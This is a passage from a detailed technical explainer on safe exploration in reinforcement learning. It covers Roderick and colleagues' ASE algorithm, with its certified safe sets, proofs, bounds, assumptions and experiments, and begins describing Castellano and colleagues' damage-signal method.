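The limit applies to the expected cost, so a limit of 0.1 allows the agent to take the costly action in one episode out of ten. An agent with a complete abstraction could also meet a standard that allows no harm, by deleting dangerous pairs from the abstract model before its first step, and would then have nothing left to learn about safety. But such a model is hard to obtain. The tightrope walker's model would have to include the chance of losing her balance when she rushes, which she doesn't know.

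### Learning the similarity from data

If the agent could learn how similar its actions are, the designer wouldn't have to know. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* assumes a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change, but notes that one can also approximate it from data. Murali and colleagues make a similar point in favour of such constants.

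Estimating $L_s$ from samples could strand the muddy robot. On clean ground, moving its starting point by one metre moves its landing point by exactly one metre, so all the samples from its initial safe set suggest that $L_s$ is 1. The true value is 3. If the robot used 1, the known jump from 3 to 0 and its mirror image would make everything up to position 6 look safe in the first round, and everything up to 9 in the second. At 9 the robot can't move at all. The steepest change observed so far is only a lower bound on $L_s$, but the guarantee needs an upper bound that also holds where the agent hasn't been.

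Learning an abstraction leads to the same difficulty. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds one from the agent's experience and uses it as a *shield*, which blocks actions that look unsafe. The paper proves that the shield works once the data are rich enough to produce a correct abstraction. But the shield also restricts which data the agent can collect, and safety is guaranteed only in the limit, so the agent may come to harm before then. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) also builds an abstract model from experience, then uses it to create small simulations of dangerous situations where the agent can practise without real consequences. The aim is to discourage the agent from repeating risky behaviour, so the agent may first have to behave riskily in the real environment.

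## How the certified safe set is enlarged

An agent can learn where an untried action leads by copying samples from a similar action, but it still has to decide whether to take that action. Even if a tightrope walker knows that walking from B, the near end of the rope, leads only to B or to the far platform C, she also needs something harmless to do at C and a safe way home. In ASE, Roderick and colleagues' Algorithm 2 checks these requirements for many actions together, because the safety of one action depends on which others are available afterwards.

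The *certified safe set* $\hat Z_{\text{safe}}$ contains the state-action pairs that the agent may use. It starts as the initial safe set $Z_0$ and can only grow.

### The procedure

1. Collect as *candidates* all pairs outside the certified set that have a non-negative reward and a confidence width below $\tau/2$.
2. Run the *reachability loop*. Keep the candidates whose state already has a certified action, then any candidate whose state is a possible next state of a certified pair or of a pair kept so far. Repeat until nothing more qualifies, and drop the rest.
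3. Run the *return loop*. Starting from an empty list, add a pair that survived step 2 if at least one of its possible next states has an action that is certified or already on the list. Repeat until nothing more qualifies, and drop the rest.
4. Run the *closedness loop*. Remove any remaining pair with a possible next state that has no certified or remaining action. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.
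5. Treat the survivors as the new candidates and go back to step 2. When a full round drops nothing, add the survivors to the certified set.

A next state counts as possible if its estimated probability is positive. For a candidate, these are exactly the states that can follow under the true dynamics, because the candidate's width is below $\tau/2$. The procedure uses the estimated probabilities only for this purpose.

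### A run on the tightrope example

In the six-state example, $Z_0$ contains stay and go at platform A, and back at B. Suppose practice elsewhere has brought the width of every other pair below $\tau/2$. The action at F, the ground, has a negative reward, which leaves eight candidates. All of them pass the reachability loop, since walk and rush start at B and the others can follow from these two.

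| Candidate | Possible next states | Return loop | Closedness loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, walk | C, B | kept | kept |
| B, rush | C, D | kept | removed |
| C, rest | C | kept | kept |
| C, return | B | kept | kept |
| C, leap | E | dropped | |
| D, struggle | D, F | dropped | |
| D, slide | F | dropped | |
| E, sit | E | dropped | |

The return loop first adds walk and return, because both can lead to B. Once return is added, C has a path back, so rest and rush qualify too. No action at D or E leads back, so the loop excludes struggle, slide, sit and leap. The closedness loop then removes rush because it can lead to D, where no action is left. A second round changes nothing, so the algorithm adds walk, rest and return. The certified set now has six pairs and equals the returnable safe set $Z_{\text{safe}}$.

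Suppose that return is the only pair that the agent has not yet estimated well enough. Walk still passes the return loop, since a failed attempt leaves the agent at B. But rest leads only to C, and without return nothing at C leads home, so the return loop removes rest. The closedness loop then removes walk, because the agent might arrive at C with no certified action. The algorithm therefore adds nothing, although the agent already knows that it could walk to C and rest there forever without harm. Once return is well estimated, all three pairs enter the set together.

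### What each step prevents

The loops check only where actions lead, so only the reward test protects against harm that the agent can come back from. If an ambulance took every fallen walker back to platform A, the action at F would lead to A and pass all three loops. Without the reward test, the algorithm would then certify the fall, along with rush, struggle and slide.

The width test prevents mistakes about where an action leads, such as taking rush for a harmless action after a few lucky tries.

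Leaving out the closedness loop causes the most direct harm. Rush would then enter the certified set because it usually reaches C, from which the walker can get home, even though one rush in ten makes her lose her balance.

Without the return loop, the procedure would certify leap and sit, giving the same eight pairs as the deletion procedure for known dynamics. The walker would never fall, but she could jump to the ledge and be stuck there. If the ledge had a safe exit that she hadn't yet verified, the ledge would be one of the false islands that the return requirement is meant to exclude.

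Leaving out the reachability loop slows learning but causes no harm. Suppose the walker has good estimates for rest and return but not for walk or rush. Rest and return form a safe region around C, but she has no certified way to get there. If ASE added these actions to the safe set anyway and then chose rest as the next action to sample, she would wait at B, unable to reach a state where she could rest.

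The outer repetition is necessary because the closedness loop can remove a pair that other pairs need for a way home. Suppose the ledge E has an action, climb, that reaches B with probability 0.9 and ends in a fall with probability 0.1. In the first round, the return loop keeps climb, sit and leap, since climb offers some chance of getting home. The closedness loop then removes climb but keeps sit and leap, because a walker on the ledge can always go on sitting. If the algorithm stopped there, it would certify leap even though the ledge has no safe exit. In the second round, the return loop removes sit and leap because, without climb, neither offers a way home.

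### Why the enlarged set is safe

The proofs assume that every confidence width bounds the error of its estimate, which holds throughout the run with probability at least $1-\delta/2$. Roderick and colleagues prove safety by induction over successive runs of the algorithm. The certified set is safe at the start because $Z_0$ is. Suppose it is safe before a run. The new pairs have non-negative rewards, and the closedness loop has checked that each of their possible next states has an action in the enlarged set. The estimates give the true next states, so the enlarged set is closed and therefore safe.

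The set also stays closed under every set of transition probabilities that fits the agent's data and assumptions. This matters because ASE plans with the most favourable dynamics it can't rule out, which may differ from the real ones. Dynamics count as possible only if they exclude every next state whose estimate is zero and whose width is below $\tau$. Algorithm 2 uses the stricter threshold $\tau/2$, but $\tau$ would be enough, even for a copied estimate. An error below $\tau$ can't give a possible next state an estimate of zero or match an impossible next state to a possible one. For an exact analogy, the looser threshold would need only a quarter of the samples.

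### From some chance of return to certain return

The definition of $Z_{\text{safe}}$ requires a return with probability 1. The return loop checks only that a pair has some chance of leading home, so the closedness loop is needed to guarantee the return.

The proof first builds a return policy. In each new state, the policy takes the first action that the return loop added for that state. This action has a positive chance of leading to a state from which the agent can already return, so by induction the agent can return from every state. A similar argument, using the reachability loop, shows that the agent has a positive chance of reaching any newly added state from anywhere in the set.

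Because the set is closed and finite, the agent can keep trying until it succeeds, which turns a positive chance of success into a certainty. A walk from B reaches C four times out of five and otherwise leaves the walker at B, where she can try again. The chance that ten walks all fail is about one in ten million. The set must be closed because a failed attempt could otherwise leave the walker somewhere she can't try again, as a failed rush does by leaving her at D.

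The argument also needs the set of states to be finite. For example, a walker in an endless corridor could have a probability of $1/(n+1)^2$ of falling through a chute that leads home at the $n$th step, and otherwise move one step further. She always has some chance of getting home and can leave the corridor only through a chute, but the probability that she walks on forever is exactly one half.

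Two details of the published proof need correcting. It changes the return policy every time the return loop adds a pair, so adding rest after return would make the walker rest at C forever. Keeping the first action for each state, as above, avoids this. The proof also assumes that every certified pair has a width below $\tau/2$, but the pairs in $Z_0$ are in the certified set before the agent has any data. ASE may have copied the estimate for such a pair from a loosely similar one, and the copy can include an impossible next state. The reachability loop follows these estimates too, so it might keep a pair that the agent can't reach. This doesn't compromise safety, because the closedness loop checks only well-estimated candidates. The simplest fix is for the reachability loop to follow only candidates, which loses nothing because certified pairs never lead out of the certified set.

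*Faster Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes with Low Treewidth* (Chatterjee and Łącki, 2013) had already combined the same two conditions for known dynamics, to describe the states from which an agent can reach a target with probability 1. These states form the largest set in which every state has a path to the target inside the set and no random transition leads outside it. This largest set is unique because the union of any two sets that satisfy both conditions also satisfies them.

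If every action had a single certain result, the closedness loop would have nothing to remove, because any action that could lead back to the safe set would always do so. Turchetta and colleagues treat their Mars rover's actions this way, so they need only two operations. The first finds the states that the rover can reach from its safe set in a single step. The second works backwards from the safe set, one step at a time, to find all the states with a safe route back to it.

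### Why the algorithm leaves out nothing it could prove safe

Because an algorithm that never added anything to $Z_0$ would also be safe, Roderick and colleagues prove that Algorithm 2 adds as much as the estimates allow. The algorithm adds an edge pair of the certified set if some policy is certain to return to the set after that action without a negative reward, and every pair the policy might use on the way back has a width below $\tau/2$. It also adds all the pairs on the way back.

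To prove this, they show that none of the loops can drop these pairs. The reachability loop keeps them all because the agent can reach each of them from the edge pair. If the return loop left some of them out, none of those could lead to the certified set or to a pair on the list, so an agent that used one could never return to the certified set, which contradicts the assumption. Now suppose the closedness loop removes some of these pairs, and consider the first one. Each of its possible next states either is in the certified set or has an action that the return policy would take there. The loop has not yet removed any of those actions, so it would not remove this pair.

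The theorem applies only to what the agent has already estimated well. To ensure that the agent can get the other estimates it needs, Roderick and colleagues assume that every edge pair in $Z_{\text{safe}}$ has a safe return path made up of pairs that are either already certified or differ from a certified pair by a $\Delta$ of at most $\tau/4$. In the tightrope example, the walker must be able to practise both crossing and coming back.

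### Growing a set compared with deleting from one

The deletion procedure for known dynamics starts with every pair and removes those that can lead to unavoidable harm. Algorithm 2 removes pairs only from the candidates, then adds the remaining candidates to a set that is already safe.

If an agent ran the deletion procedure on its own samples, it would keep an action it had never tried, because it would have no record of the action leading anywhere bad. Algorithm 2 instead keeps the action out of the set until the agent has evidence about it. A pair outside the certified set may therefore be safe, unlike a pair that the deletion procedure removes using the true dynamics.

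They also differ in the set they leave if the work is unfinished. After the first round of deletion in the tightrope example, the set still contains rush, but a learner that uses Algorithm 2 has a safe set after every completed run, however little it has learned.

The certified set never shrinks, which is a weakness when an assumption is false. Suppose the designer sets $\tau$ too high and the agent certifies walk. If walking later takes the agent to the ledge, a next state that should have been impossible, Algorithm 2 would still never reconsider walk, because it considers only pairs outside the certified set. Rechecking the certified pairs outside $Z_0$ whenever a new next state appeared would catch such mistakes, provided the agent survived the first one.

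### Computing cost

Let $N=|S||A|$ be the number of state-action pairs. Every round except the last drops at least one candidate, and every pass through a loop except the last adds or removes at least one pair. The algorithm therefore runs for at most about $N$ rounds, and each loop makes at most about $N$ passes, checking up to $N$ pairs per pass. Roderick and colleagues conclude that the running time is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions.

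Polynomial time can still be long with 10,000 states and four actions per state, since $N$ is then 40,000 and three loops could require about 200 trillion checks. A program that keeps a list of the pairs leading to each state can complete each loop in time proportional to the number of possible transitions. Each pair has at most $1/\tau$ next states, so with $\tau=0.1$ the worst case falls to about 50 billion steps. Most runs should need far fewer, since the number of rounds is usually small (two in the tightrope example).

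In effect, Algorithm 2 finds the largest end component (the kind of closed, communicating set that Ashok and colleagues look for in simulations) that contains $Z_0$ and uses only certified pairs and candidates. Faster algorithms exist for the closely related problem of finding all the largest end components. *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018) gives the best time bound then known as $\min(n^2,m^{1.5})$, where $n$ is the number of states and $m$ the number of transitions. *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (2019) reduces the expected time to nearly proportional to $m$ by updating the connected parts of the graph after each deletion instead of recomputing them.

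A better worst-case bound doesn't always make a program faster. *INTERLEAVE* (Bansal and Singh, 2025) studies programs that represent sets of states by compact diagrams instead of listing each state. Bansal and Singh report that, in an earlier comparison, a simple method of this kind outperformed newer ones with better bounds. The simple method finds all the strongly connected parts of the graph, deletes the state-action pairs that can lead out of them, and repeats. Their algorithm has the same worst-case bound but deletes many of these pairs as soon as it can tell that they don't belong to any end component. On 368 test models with a limit of 240 seconds each, it solved 19 more than the simple method, and it was 3.81 times as fast on average on the 149 that both solved. More than half of the models were apparently too hard for either method. The number of states is a serious obstacle because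 it grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. For example, ten variables with ten values each give ten billion states.

A learner also has to repeat the calculation as its data grow. In 2013, Chatterjee and Łącki reported that the best methods for updating the end components after adding or removing an action took time proportional to the number of states, averaged over many updates. They found much faster methods for removals in graphs with a simple, tree-like structure, but left additions open. ASE has to handle additions because new candidates appear as it learns.

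As written, ASE runs Algorithm 2 after every new sample of a pair until it has $m$ samples of that pair. Most of these runs are unnecessary. Once a pair's width is below $\tau/2$, further samples don't change its set of possible next states, so the result can change only when another pair becomes a candidate. This happens at most $N$ times in the whole run. Updating the widths is harder to avoid, because the published procedure compares every pair with every other to find the best analogy. With 40,000 pairs, each update takes 1.6 billion comparisons, though comparing only the newly sampled pair with the others would take about 40,000.

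In their experiments, Roderick and colleagues recalculated the safe sets only every 100 steps to save time. This delays the discovery of new safe actions but adds no risk, since the old certified set remains safe.

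## Which actions to sample, and what is guaranteed and measured

An agent that can learn about risky actions by practising similar ones in safety still has to choose which actions to practise. It could try every safe action, but many may never help it earn a reward. Turchetta and colleagues' simulated Mars rover tried to explore all the ground it could safely reach. Roderick and colleagues' ASE instead plans a route to the reward first, then practises only what it needs to certify that route. It can plan this way because the rewards are known from the start.

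### Planning with the most favourable dynamics

The route comes from the *goal policy*, which ASE computes with model-based interval estimation (MBIE), a method by Strehl and Littman. MBIE plans as though every unknown will turn out well. For each state-action pair, it considers all the next-state probabilities $\tilde T$ that lie within the confidence width of the estimate, and uses the ones that promise the most future reward:

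$$\tilde Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\max_{\tilde T}\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s')\,\max_{a'}\tilde Q(s',a').$$

Here $\tilde Q(s,a)$ is the optimistic value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. ASE excludes from the plan every state-action pair that has a negative reward or that it has already rejected as unsafe.

An agent that plans this way doesn't overlook a good action for lack of data, because an untried action looks at least as good as it really is. If the action turns out to be worse, the new data lower its estimated value and the plan changes.

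Acting directly on such optimism would be unsafe, so ASE uses the goal policy only to choose where the agent should head and restricts its actions to the certified safe set. The agent follows the goal policy only once every state-action pair that the policy would visit is certified. Until then, it concentrates on the edge pairs, where the policy's route first leaves the certified set.

### Finding something to practise

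To certify an edge pair, the agent must know where it leads and have a safe way back from every place it could lead. ASE finds out what is missing with a breadth-first search, which examines the edge pairs first, then the pairs one step beyond them, then those two steps beyond, and so on:

1. Start with the edge pairs on the route.
2. For each pair whose width is not yet below $\tau/2$, look for similar pairs in the certified set, and mark them as worth sampling.
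3. If there is nothing to mark, move on to the pairs available in the possible next states and repeat step 2.

Suppose the tightrope example also contains a low practice rope. Its near end, far end and moment of lost balance match B, C and D on the high rope, and it has a mat in place of the ground F. The walker knows that each practice action has the same outcome probabilities as the matching action on the high rope, but practice actions earn no reward. She can get up from the mat and return to the near end, which a ladder connects to platform A. Her initial safe set contains everything on the practice rope, the ladder, and the actions stay, go and back. The leap from C to the ledge E has no practice version.

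Once she knows the back action and the actions at A well, her optimistic plan is to go to B, rush across and rest at C. Rush is the edge pair, so the search marks the practice version of rush. With $\tau=0.1$ and a permitted error of $10^{-6}$ for each width, she needs about 16,600 practice rushes in this ten-state world, from which she learns that rush can lead to C or D.

The search then moves on to the actions at C and D. It skips leap, but rest, return, struggle and slide all have practice versions, so the walker practises those too. She learns that both actions at D can end in a fall, so Algorithm 2, which selects what to add to the certified set, still doesn't certify rush. With nothing left to practise, ASE rules out rush as unsafe and plans instead to walk to C and rest there. Once the walker has practised walking enough, Algorithm 2 certifies walk, rest and return together, which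 puts the whole route inside the certified set.

ASE gives up an edge pair when the pair is still uncertified and the search finds nothing more to sample. The pair may be harmless. For example, if sitting on the ledge earned a reward, ASE would consider leap and then give it up, although nobody ever falls from the ledge. Giving up the pair is still correct for the purposes of the guarantee, because Roderick and colleagues assume that the agent can practise a return path from every edge pair in the returnable safe set. A pair with nothing left to practise must therefore lie outside that set.

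Rejecting rush in this way would take more than 300,000 steps. To practise slide, the walker must first lose her balance, which takes about ten practice rushes and nine trips back from the far end. That is about 19 steps of preparation for each of the required 16,600 slides. But because the ropes behave alike, one slide that ends on the mat is enough to show that slide can lead to a fall. Many samples are needed only to show that an outcome is impossible. A walker who used this difference could reject rush after losing her balance once and seeing both struggle and slide end on the mat.

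### Switching between three policies

ASE uses two other policies. The *exploration policy* takes the agent to the pairs that the search has marked, and its only reward is for visiting one of them. The *switching policy* returns the agent to the planned route, and its only reward is for reaching a pair on that route. Both policies use only certified pairs.

The rule for choosing between them is as follows:

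- If the route includes uncertified pairs and the search has found something to practise, the agent follows the exploration policy.
- If the whole route is certified and the agent is on it, the agent follows the goal policy.
- If the whole route is certified but the agent is somewhere else, the agent follows the switching policy until it reaches the route.

If the route includes uncertified pairs and there is nothing to practise, ASE gives up the edge pairs on the route and plans again before the agent moves.

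The walker in the example first follows the exploration policy down the ladder. After she has certified walk, rest and return, she follows the switching policy back up to A and the goal policy across. The goal policy may still change after that. Suppose she believed that walking always succeeded, then found by trying it that one attempt in five leaves her at B. The new data would lower the estimated value of walking, and ASE would check whether another route now looked better.

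ASE needs the switching policy because the goal policy's plan begins at the agent's fixed starting state, and practice may have taken the agent far from that state by the time the route is certified. ASE can always return the agent there because the certified set is communicating.

### The Safe-PAC-MDP guarantee

Roderick and colleagues call an algorithm *Safe-PAC-MDP* if it meets two requirements with probability at least $1-\delta$. It must never take an action with a negative reward, and it may take only a limited number of steps at which it does much worse than the best safe policy. A step $t$ counts towards that limit if

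$$V^{\mathcal{A}_t}(s_t)<V^{\pi^*_{\text{safe}}}(s_t)-\epsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{A}_t$ is everything the algorithm will do from step $t$ onwards and $\pi^*_{\text{safe}}$ is the best policy that stays within the returnable safe set. The limit must be polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$, $1/(1-\gamma)$, $1/\tau$ and the *communication time* $H$, which is roughly the number of steps needed to travel between two states of a safe region.

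The definition in the paper has the inequality reversed, so it counts the steps at which the agent does well. A perfect agent that ran forever would fail because infinitely many of its steps would be counted. Roderick and colleagues' poster for the paper states the intended meaning, a finite number of "ε-sub-optimal steps".

Under this definition, every practice step counts as sub-optimal when $\epsilon=0.1$. The best returnable policy from platform A has a value of about 7.9, but a walker with thousands of practice steps ahead of her can expect almost no discounted reward, because her reward comes so late. The guarantee allows these steps because their total number is limited.

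The guarantee limits the total number of bad steps, but not when they occur. A learner might behave well for a million steps, then reach a rarely visited state where its estimates are poor.

### Theorem 1

The main theorem states that ASE is Safe-PAC-MDP. The number of sub-optimal steps is at most

$$O\!\left(H\,m\,|S||A|\,\frac{1}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $m$ is the largest number of samples that ASE uses for any pair. The theorem sets

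$$m=O\!\left(\frac{|S|}{\tilde\epsilon^2}+\frac{1}{\tilde\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{|S||A|}{\tilde\epsilon}\right).$$

The estimated probabilities must be accurate to within $\tilde\epsilon$. This number can't be larger than $\tau$, because the agent must find every possible next state. It also can't be larger than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)^2$, because the agent must plan well. The notation $O(\cdot)$ omits a constant factor.

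Most of the first formula follows from counting. There are $|S||A|$ state-action pairs, and ASE uses at most $m$ samples of each, so it can learn something new at most $m|S||A|$ times. Reaching the next useful sample may take about $H$ steps.

The factor $1/(\epsilon(1-\gamma))$ comes from the time the agent spends following the goal policy. The optimistic value of this policy is at least the value of the best safe policy. If the agent's actual expected return is more than $\epsilon$ lower, the optimistic model must be wrong about something the agent could soon encounter. Values are at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the chance of encountering this error soon is at least roughly $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$. The agent can therefore expect to encounter it, and collect a useful sample, after about $1/(\epsilon(1-\gamma))$ attempts.

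This argument works only if the goal policy never excludes a pair that the best safe policy needs. ASE excludes the pairs it has given up on, so those pairs must actually lie outside the returnable safe set. The proof of near-optimal behaviour therefore needs the assumption about return paths.

### How loose the bound is

A polynomial bound can still be very large. The original tightrope example has six states and twelve pairs. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, $\epsilon(1-\gamma)^2$ is 0.001. The formula for $m$ then gives about 15 million samples per pair, and the hidden constant could easily raise this to several tens of millions.

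The bound on the number of sub-optimal steps is far larger still. With $H=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, it is about 550 billion, again without the constant, even though the walker has only six places to be and no more than two or three actions at most of them. At one step per second, she would need more than 17,000 years to take that many steps.

The theorem covers the worst dynamics that its assumptions allow, so real learning may be much faster. It shows that the number of bad steps doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but it doesn't predict how long training will take. An engineer who wanted to use ASE would have to estimate that by simulation.

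Planning accounts for most of $m$, so a designer who cared only about safety could make $m$ much lower by accepting a larger $\epsilon$, which would give up some reward but leave the guarantee against harm unchanged.

### The five assumptions

The theorem takes the designer's analogies to be true and makes five further assumptions. They differ in what goes wrong if they are false.

| Assumption | If it is false |
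|---|---|
| The agent starts in an initial set that is safe and communicating | The agent may come to harm, or be unable to practise |
| The returnable safe set is communicating | Usually little, since the agent never reaches the parts that are cut off |
| Every non-zero transition probability is at least $\tau$ | The agent may certify a dangerous action |
| Every edge pair in the returnable safe set has a return path that the agent can practise | The agent may give up good regions forever |
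| The communication time is polynomial in the number of states | Learning may take exponentially long |

Safety depends on the initial set being safe, on $\tau$ being low enough and on the analogies being true. If only the assumptions about return paths and communication time fail, the agent stays safe but may earn too little reward.

Assuming a safe initial set is often realistic, because an engineer can usually describe some place where a robot can do no harm. It is harder to find one where the robot can also learn what it needs to know. A hospital robot may be safe in a bare storeroom, but it won't learn there how its wheels behave on a ramp.

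The second assumption is the mildest. The third is reasonable when the designer knows the possible outcomes and can calculate the smallest probability, as in a card game, but it is much harder to justify for a robot on a real floor.

#### Similar return paths

The assumption about return paths is the most demanding. At every stage of learning, every uncertified pair on the way back must be within $\tau/4$ of a certified one.

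Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner starts on a carpeted landing, and a metal strip separates the carpet from a dusty kitchen. Crossing the strip is safe in both directions, but nothing on the landing behaves like the strip, so the robot has nothing to practise on and never crosses. The best safe policy would clean the kitchen. If cleaning it earns enough reward, the robot falls short of that policy by more than $\epsilon$ at every step of an endless run.

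The robot also needs practice at getting back, not just at going out. If the landing had a low step that the robot could drive down but not up, it could learn to descend there, but not to climb the gentler step between the kitchen and the landing. It would then have to stay out of the kitchen, even if it were certain of getting in safely.

The similarity requirement is also very strict when $\tau$ is small. With $\tau=0.01$, the probabilities of the two actions may differ by at most 0.0025 in total, so a designer who doesn't know how an action behaves must still know that it behaves like another one to within a quarter of a percentage point. This is plausible when both actions follow from the same mechanism, as with two identical tiles, but hardly ever when the designer judges by general resemblance.

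The assumption is easier to satisfy when similarity changes gradually, as it may along a rope. Once the walker has certified the second metre, she can practise on it and use those samples to certify the third. Each newly certified metre provides its own data, so small differences don't build up. She could eventually certify the middle, even though it is nothing like where she started.

#### Travel time

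The fifth assumption is needed because an agent may be certain to reach a state eventually but take extremely long to get there. Roderick and colleagues illustrate exponential travel time with a random walk, but the example is wrong because a symmetric walk, which moves forwards or backwards with equal probability, takes only about $n^2$ steps to travel $n$ places along a bounded line.

The time grows exponentially with distance when the walk drifts against the agent. Suppose a robot has to climb 20 places up a slippery slope, and a wall at the bottom stops it from sliding further down. If it moves up or down with equal probability, it needs 420 steps on average. If it moves up with probability 1/3 and down with probability 2/3, it needs about 6.3 million steps on average. In the second case, each additional place roughly doubles the time.

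Such a robot would stay safe while it struggled up the slope and would reach the top with probability 1. But if it had to climb the slope for every sample, the guarantee of near-optimal behaviour would be useless in practice. Requiring that an agent be certain to return has the same weakness, because it doesn't limit how long the return may take.

### The two experiments

Roderick and colleagues tested ASE in two simulated worlds, with five trials of each method. They compared it with MBIE acting directly on its optimistic plans and with two other standard learners. R-Max treats every pair that it hasn't sampled often enough as though it led to the highest possible reward. The *ε-greedy* method usually takes the action that looks best but sometimes takes a random one. (This ε is the probability of a random action and has nothing to do with the $\epsilon$ in the theorem.)

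None of these three learners avoids danger during training. Roderick and colleagues therefore also ran safe versions of R-Max and ε-greedy, which could choose only certified actions, and an undirected version of ASE, designed to enlarge the safe set in every direction, not just along the route to the goal.

#### Islands in a grid

The first world is a grid with a central island of 7 by 7 safe squares. Four 5 by 5 islands lie around it, and a line of dangerous squares one square wide separates them from the centre. One of the outer islands contains the goal. Every action taken on a dangerous square gives a reward of −1 and ends the attempt. Moving onto a dangerous square has no penalty, so this is a simple case of delayed danger.

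The agent can step one square in any of four directions or jump two squares, which is enough to clear the dangerous line. But 60% of its moves slip, landing it one square to the left or right of its target with equal probability, so even a single step along the shore can end on a dangerous square. A jump from the middle of the shore is safe because the agent lands on the outer island whether or not it slips.

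The agent's initial safe set covers the central island, apart from its corners, and includes only actions that are certain to keep it there. Under its analogies, an action works the same way on nearby squares. It can therefore practise jumping in the middle of the central island, learn that it may land to either side, and work out which jumps across the line are safe. It must also practise the opposite jump, because it has to be able to come back.

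The layout clearly favors ASE over undirected exploration. A learner that enlarges its safe set in every direction spends time certifying jumps to all four outer islands. ASE is given the reward function, so it can ignore the three islands that contain no reward.

#### A platform game

The second world is the platform game with icy ground, in which a character runs and jumps between three platforms. The state is the character's horizontal and vertical position and its speed in each direction. On the ground, the character can change its horizontal speed and decide whether to jump. In the air, gravity pulls it down and it has no control, so it can't correct a bad jump halfway.

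The first platform has concrete, the unpredictable ice, and sand, where every jump is too low to clear a gap. The other two platforms are concrete, and the last one contains the goal. Falling into a gap gives a reward of −1 and ends the attempt.

The initial safe set contains every action that is sure to keep the character on the first platform. Under the analogies, an action has the same effect wherever the surface is the same, and all movement in the air follows the same rules. To certify the first crossing, the character can jump on the concrete part of its own platform. It also has to learn how jumps to the left work, since it would need them to return.

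#### Results

The safe methods never entered an unsafe state in either world. The other learners entered the following average numbers of unsafe states:

| Method | Grid | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| ASE and the other safe methods | 0 | 0 |
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-Max | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |

R-Max's high number in the grid is expected, because it assigns a high value to a fatal step until it has taken that step a fixed number of times, and a grid with long shores has many fatal steps. MBIE lowers its estimate a little after every sample, so it learns to avoid each fatal step sooner. Even so, driving a real robot off the edge 85 times during training would be expensive.

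Roderick and colleagues also report that ASE took far fewer sub-optimal actions than the other safe algorithms. This result tests the sampling rule better than harm avoidance does, because the safe versions of R-Max and ε-greedy also avoided harm by using the certified set. However, they wasted time sampling actions irrelevant to reaching the goal.

### What the comparison does not test

Five trials without an accident are weak evidence about how often accidents happen. If ASE had an accident in 45% of runs, it would still complete five runs safely about 5% of the time. The case for ASE's safety therefore rests mainly on the proof, and the experiments show that ASE can also learn something useful while staying safe.

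The experiments don't test the assumptions behind that proof, because the assumptions were true by design. Roderick and colleagues wrote both the simulations and the analogies, so they could make the analogies exact. In practice, someone who doesn't know the dynamics would have to supply the analogies.

Both initial safe sets were also ideal places to practise, because the first platform contained every surface in the game and the central island allowed every kind of jump. A world with a useful region beyond an unfamiliar surface would have tested the assumption about return paths.

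The experiments also had no rare outcomes, since the smallest non-zero probability was 0.3 in the grid and 0.5 in the platform game. An agent that makes 20 practice jumps on ice has only about a two-in-a-million chance of missing one of the two kinds of jump. An accident that happened once in 10,000 attempts would be a much harder test of whether the agent can find every possible next state.

The unsafe learners show that both worlds are dangerous to explore without precautions, but they don't address the same problem as ASE. The results support the claim that ASE's directed sampling is more efficient than simpler ways of using the same safe set, but they don't show how ASE would compare with other kinds of safe methods designed for unknown stochastic dynamics.

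### Later work

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of these experiments, an extension of the theorem, or an application of ASE to a larger system or to agents based on language models. *Ensuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms at Training and Deployment* (Roderick, 2023), the first author's later doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, covers safety after training as well as during it.

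*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar combination of optimism and caution to larger problems. It learns a probabilistic model of a system with unknown dynamics and plans optimistically where the model is uncertain, but makes pessimistic assumptions about whether a plan will satisfy the safety constraints. ASE is likewise optimistic in its goal policy and cautious in its certified set.

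*ActSafe*, by As and colleagues, demonstrates its algorithm on a humanoid robot, on the Safety Gym set of simulated tasks and on a cart that has to balance a pole. These systems have continuous states, so an agent can't list and check every state-action pair the way ASE does. *ActSafe* relies on a calibrated model, whose margins of error contain the truth, and on regularity assumptions about the constraints, instead of analogies between individual pairs. It is an alternative to ASE, so its results are not evidence that ASE works on a larger scale.

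ASE would need substantial changes to work at that scale. With ten billion states and $\tau=0.1$, the width test would need about 5.5 trillion samples of a single practice action. The direct test would avoid that requirement, but the agent would still have to plan over ten billion states, and the designer would still have to specify which actions in those states were alike.

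## Learning which actions are dangerous by allowing some harm

ASE treats every action outside its initial safe set as dangerous until the data show that it is safe. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) take the opposite approach and treat every action as safe until it leads to harm. Their agent starts without knowing where its actions lead or which of them do harm. After each step it receives a *damage signal*, which is 1 if the step did harm and 0 otherwise. Some harm during training is unavoidable, but they prove that the agent takes unsafe actions only a finite number of times on average.

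### Dropping an action at its first harm

In the simplest case there is only one state, so an action has no delayed effects. The agent chooses repeatedly among $K$ actions. Action $a$ does harm with an unknown probability $\mu_a$, and it is unsafe if $\mu_a>0$. The agent drops an action the first time it does harm. It never drops a safe action, because safe actions never do harm.

Castellano and colleagues measure how dangerous learning is by the agent's *exposure*, the number of times it takes an unsafe action, whether or not harm follows. An unsafe action takes $1/\mu_a$ tries on average to do harm, so the expected exposure is at most the sum of $1/\mu_a$ over the unsafe actions.

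Suppose two of ten actions are unsafe, with $\mu=0.1$. The expected exposure is then at most 20, and only two of those tries do harm. If $\mu$ were 0.001, the expected exposure could rise to 2,000, but still only two tries would do harm.

If the agent chooses uniformly among the remaining actions, its chance of harm in each round is at first 0.02, so it finds one unsafe action after 50 rounds on average. The other is then one of nine actions, which takes another 90 rounds, for a total of 140. The published bound on this time, with $M$ unsafe actions, is

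$$\frac{1}{\mu}\big[M+(K-M)\ln(M+1)\big],$$

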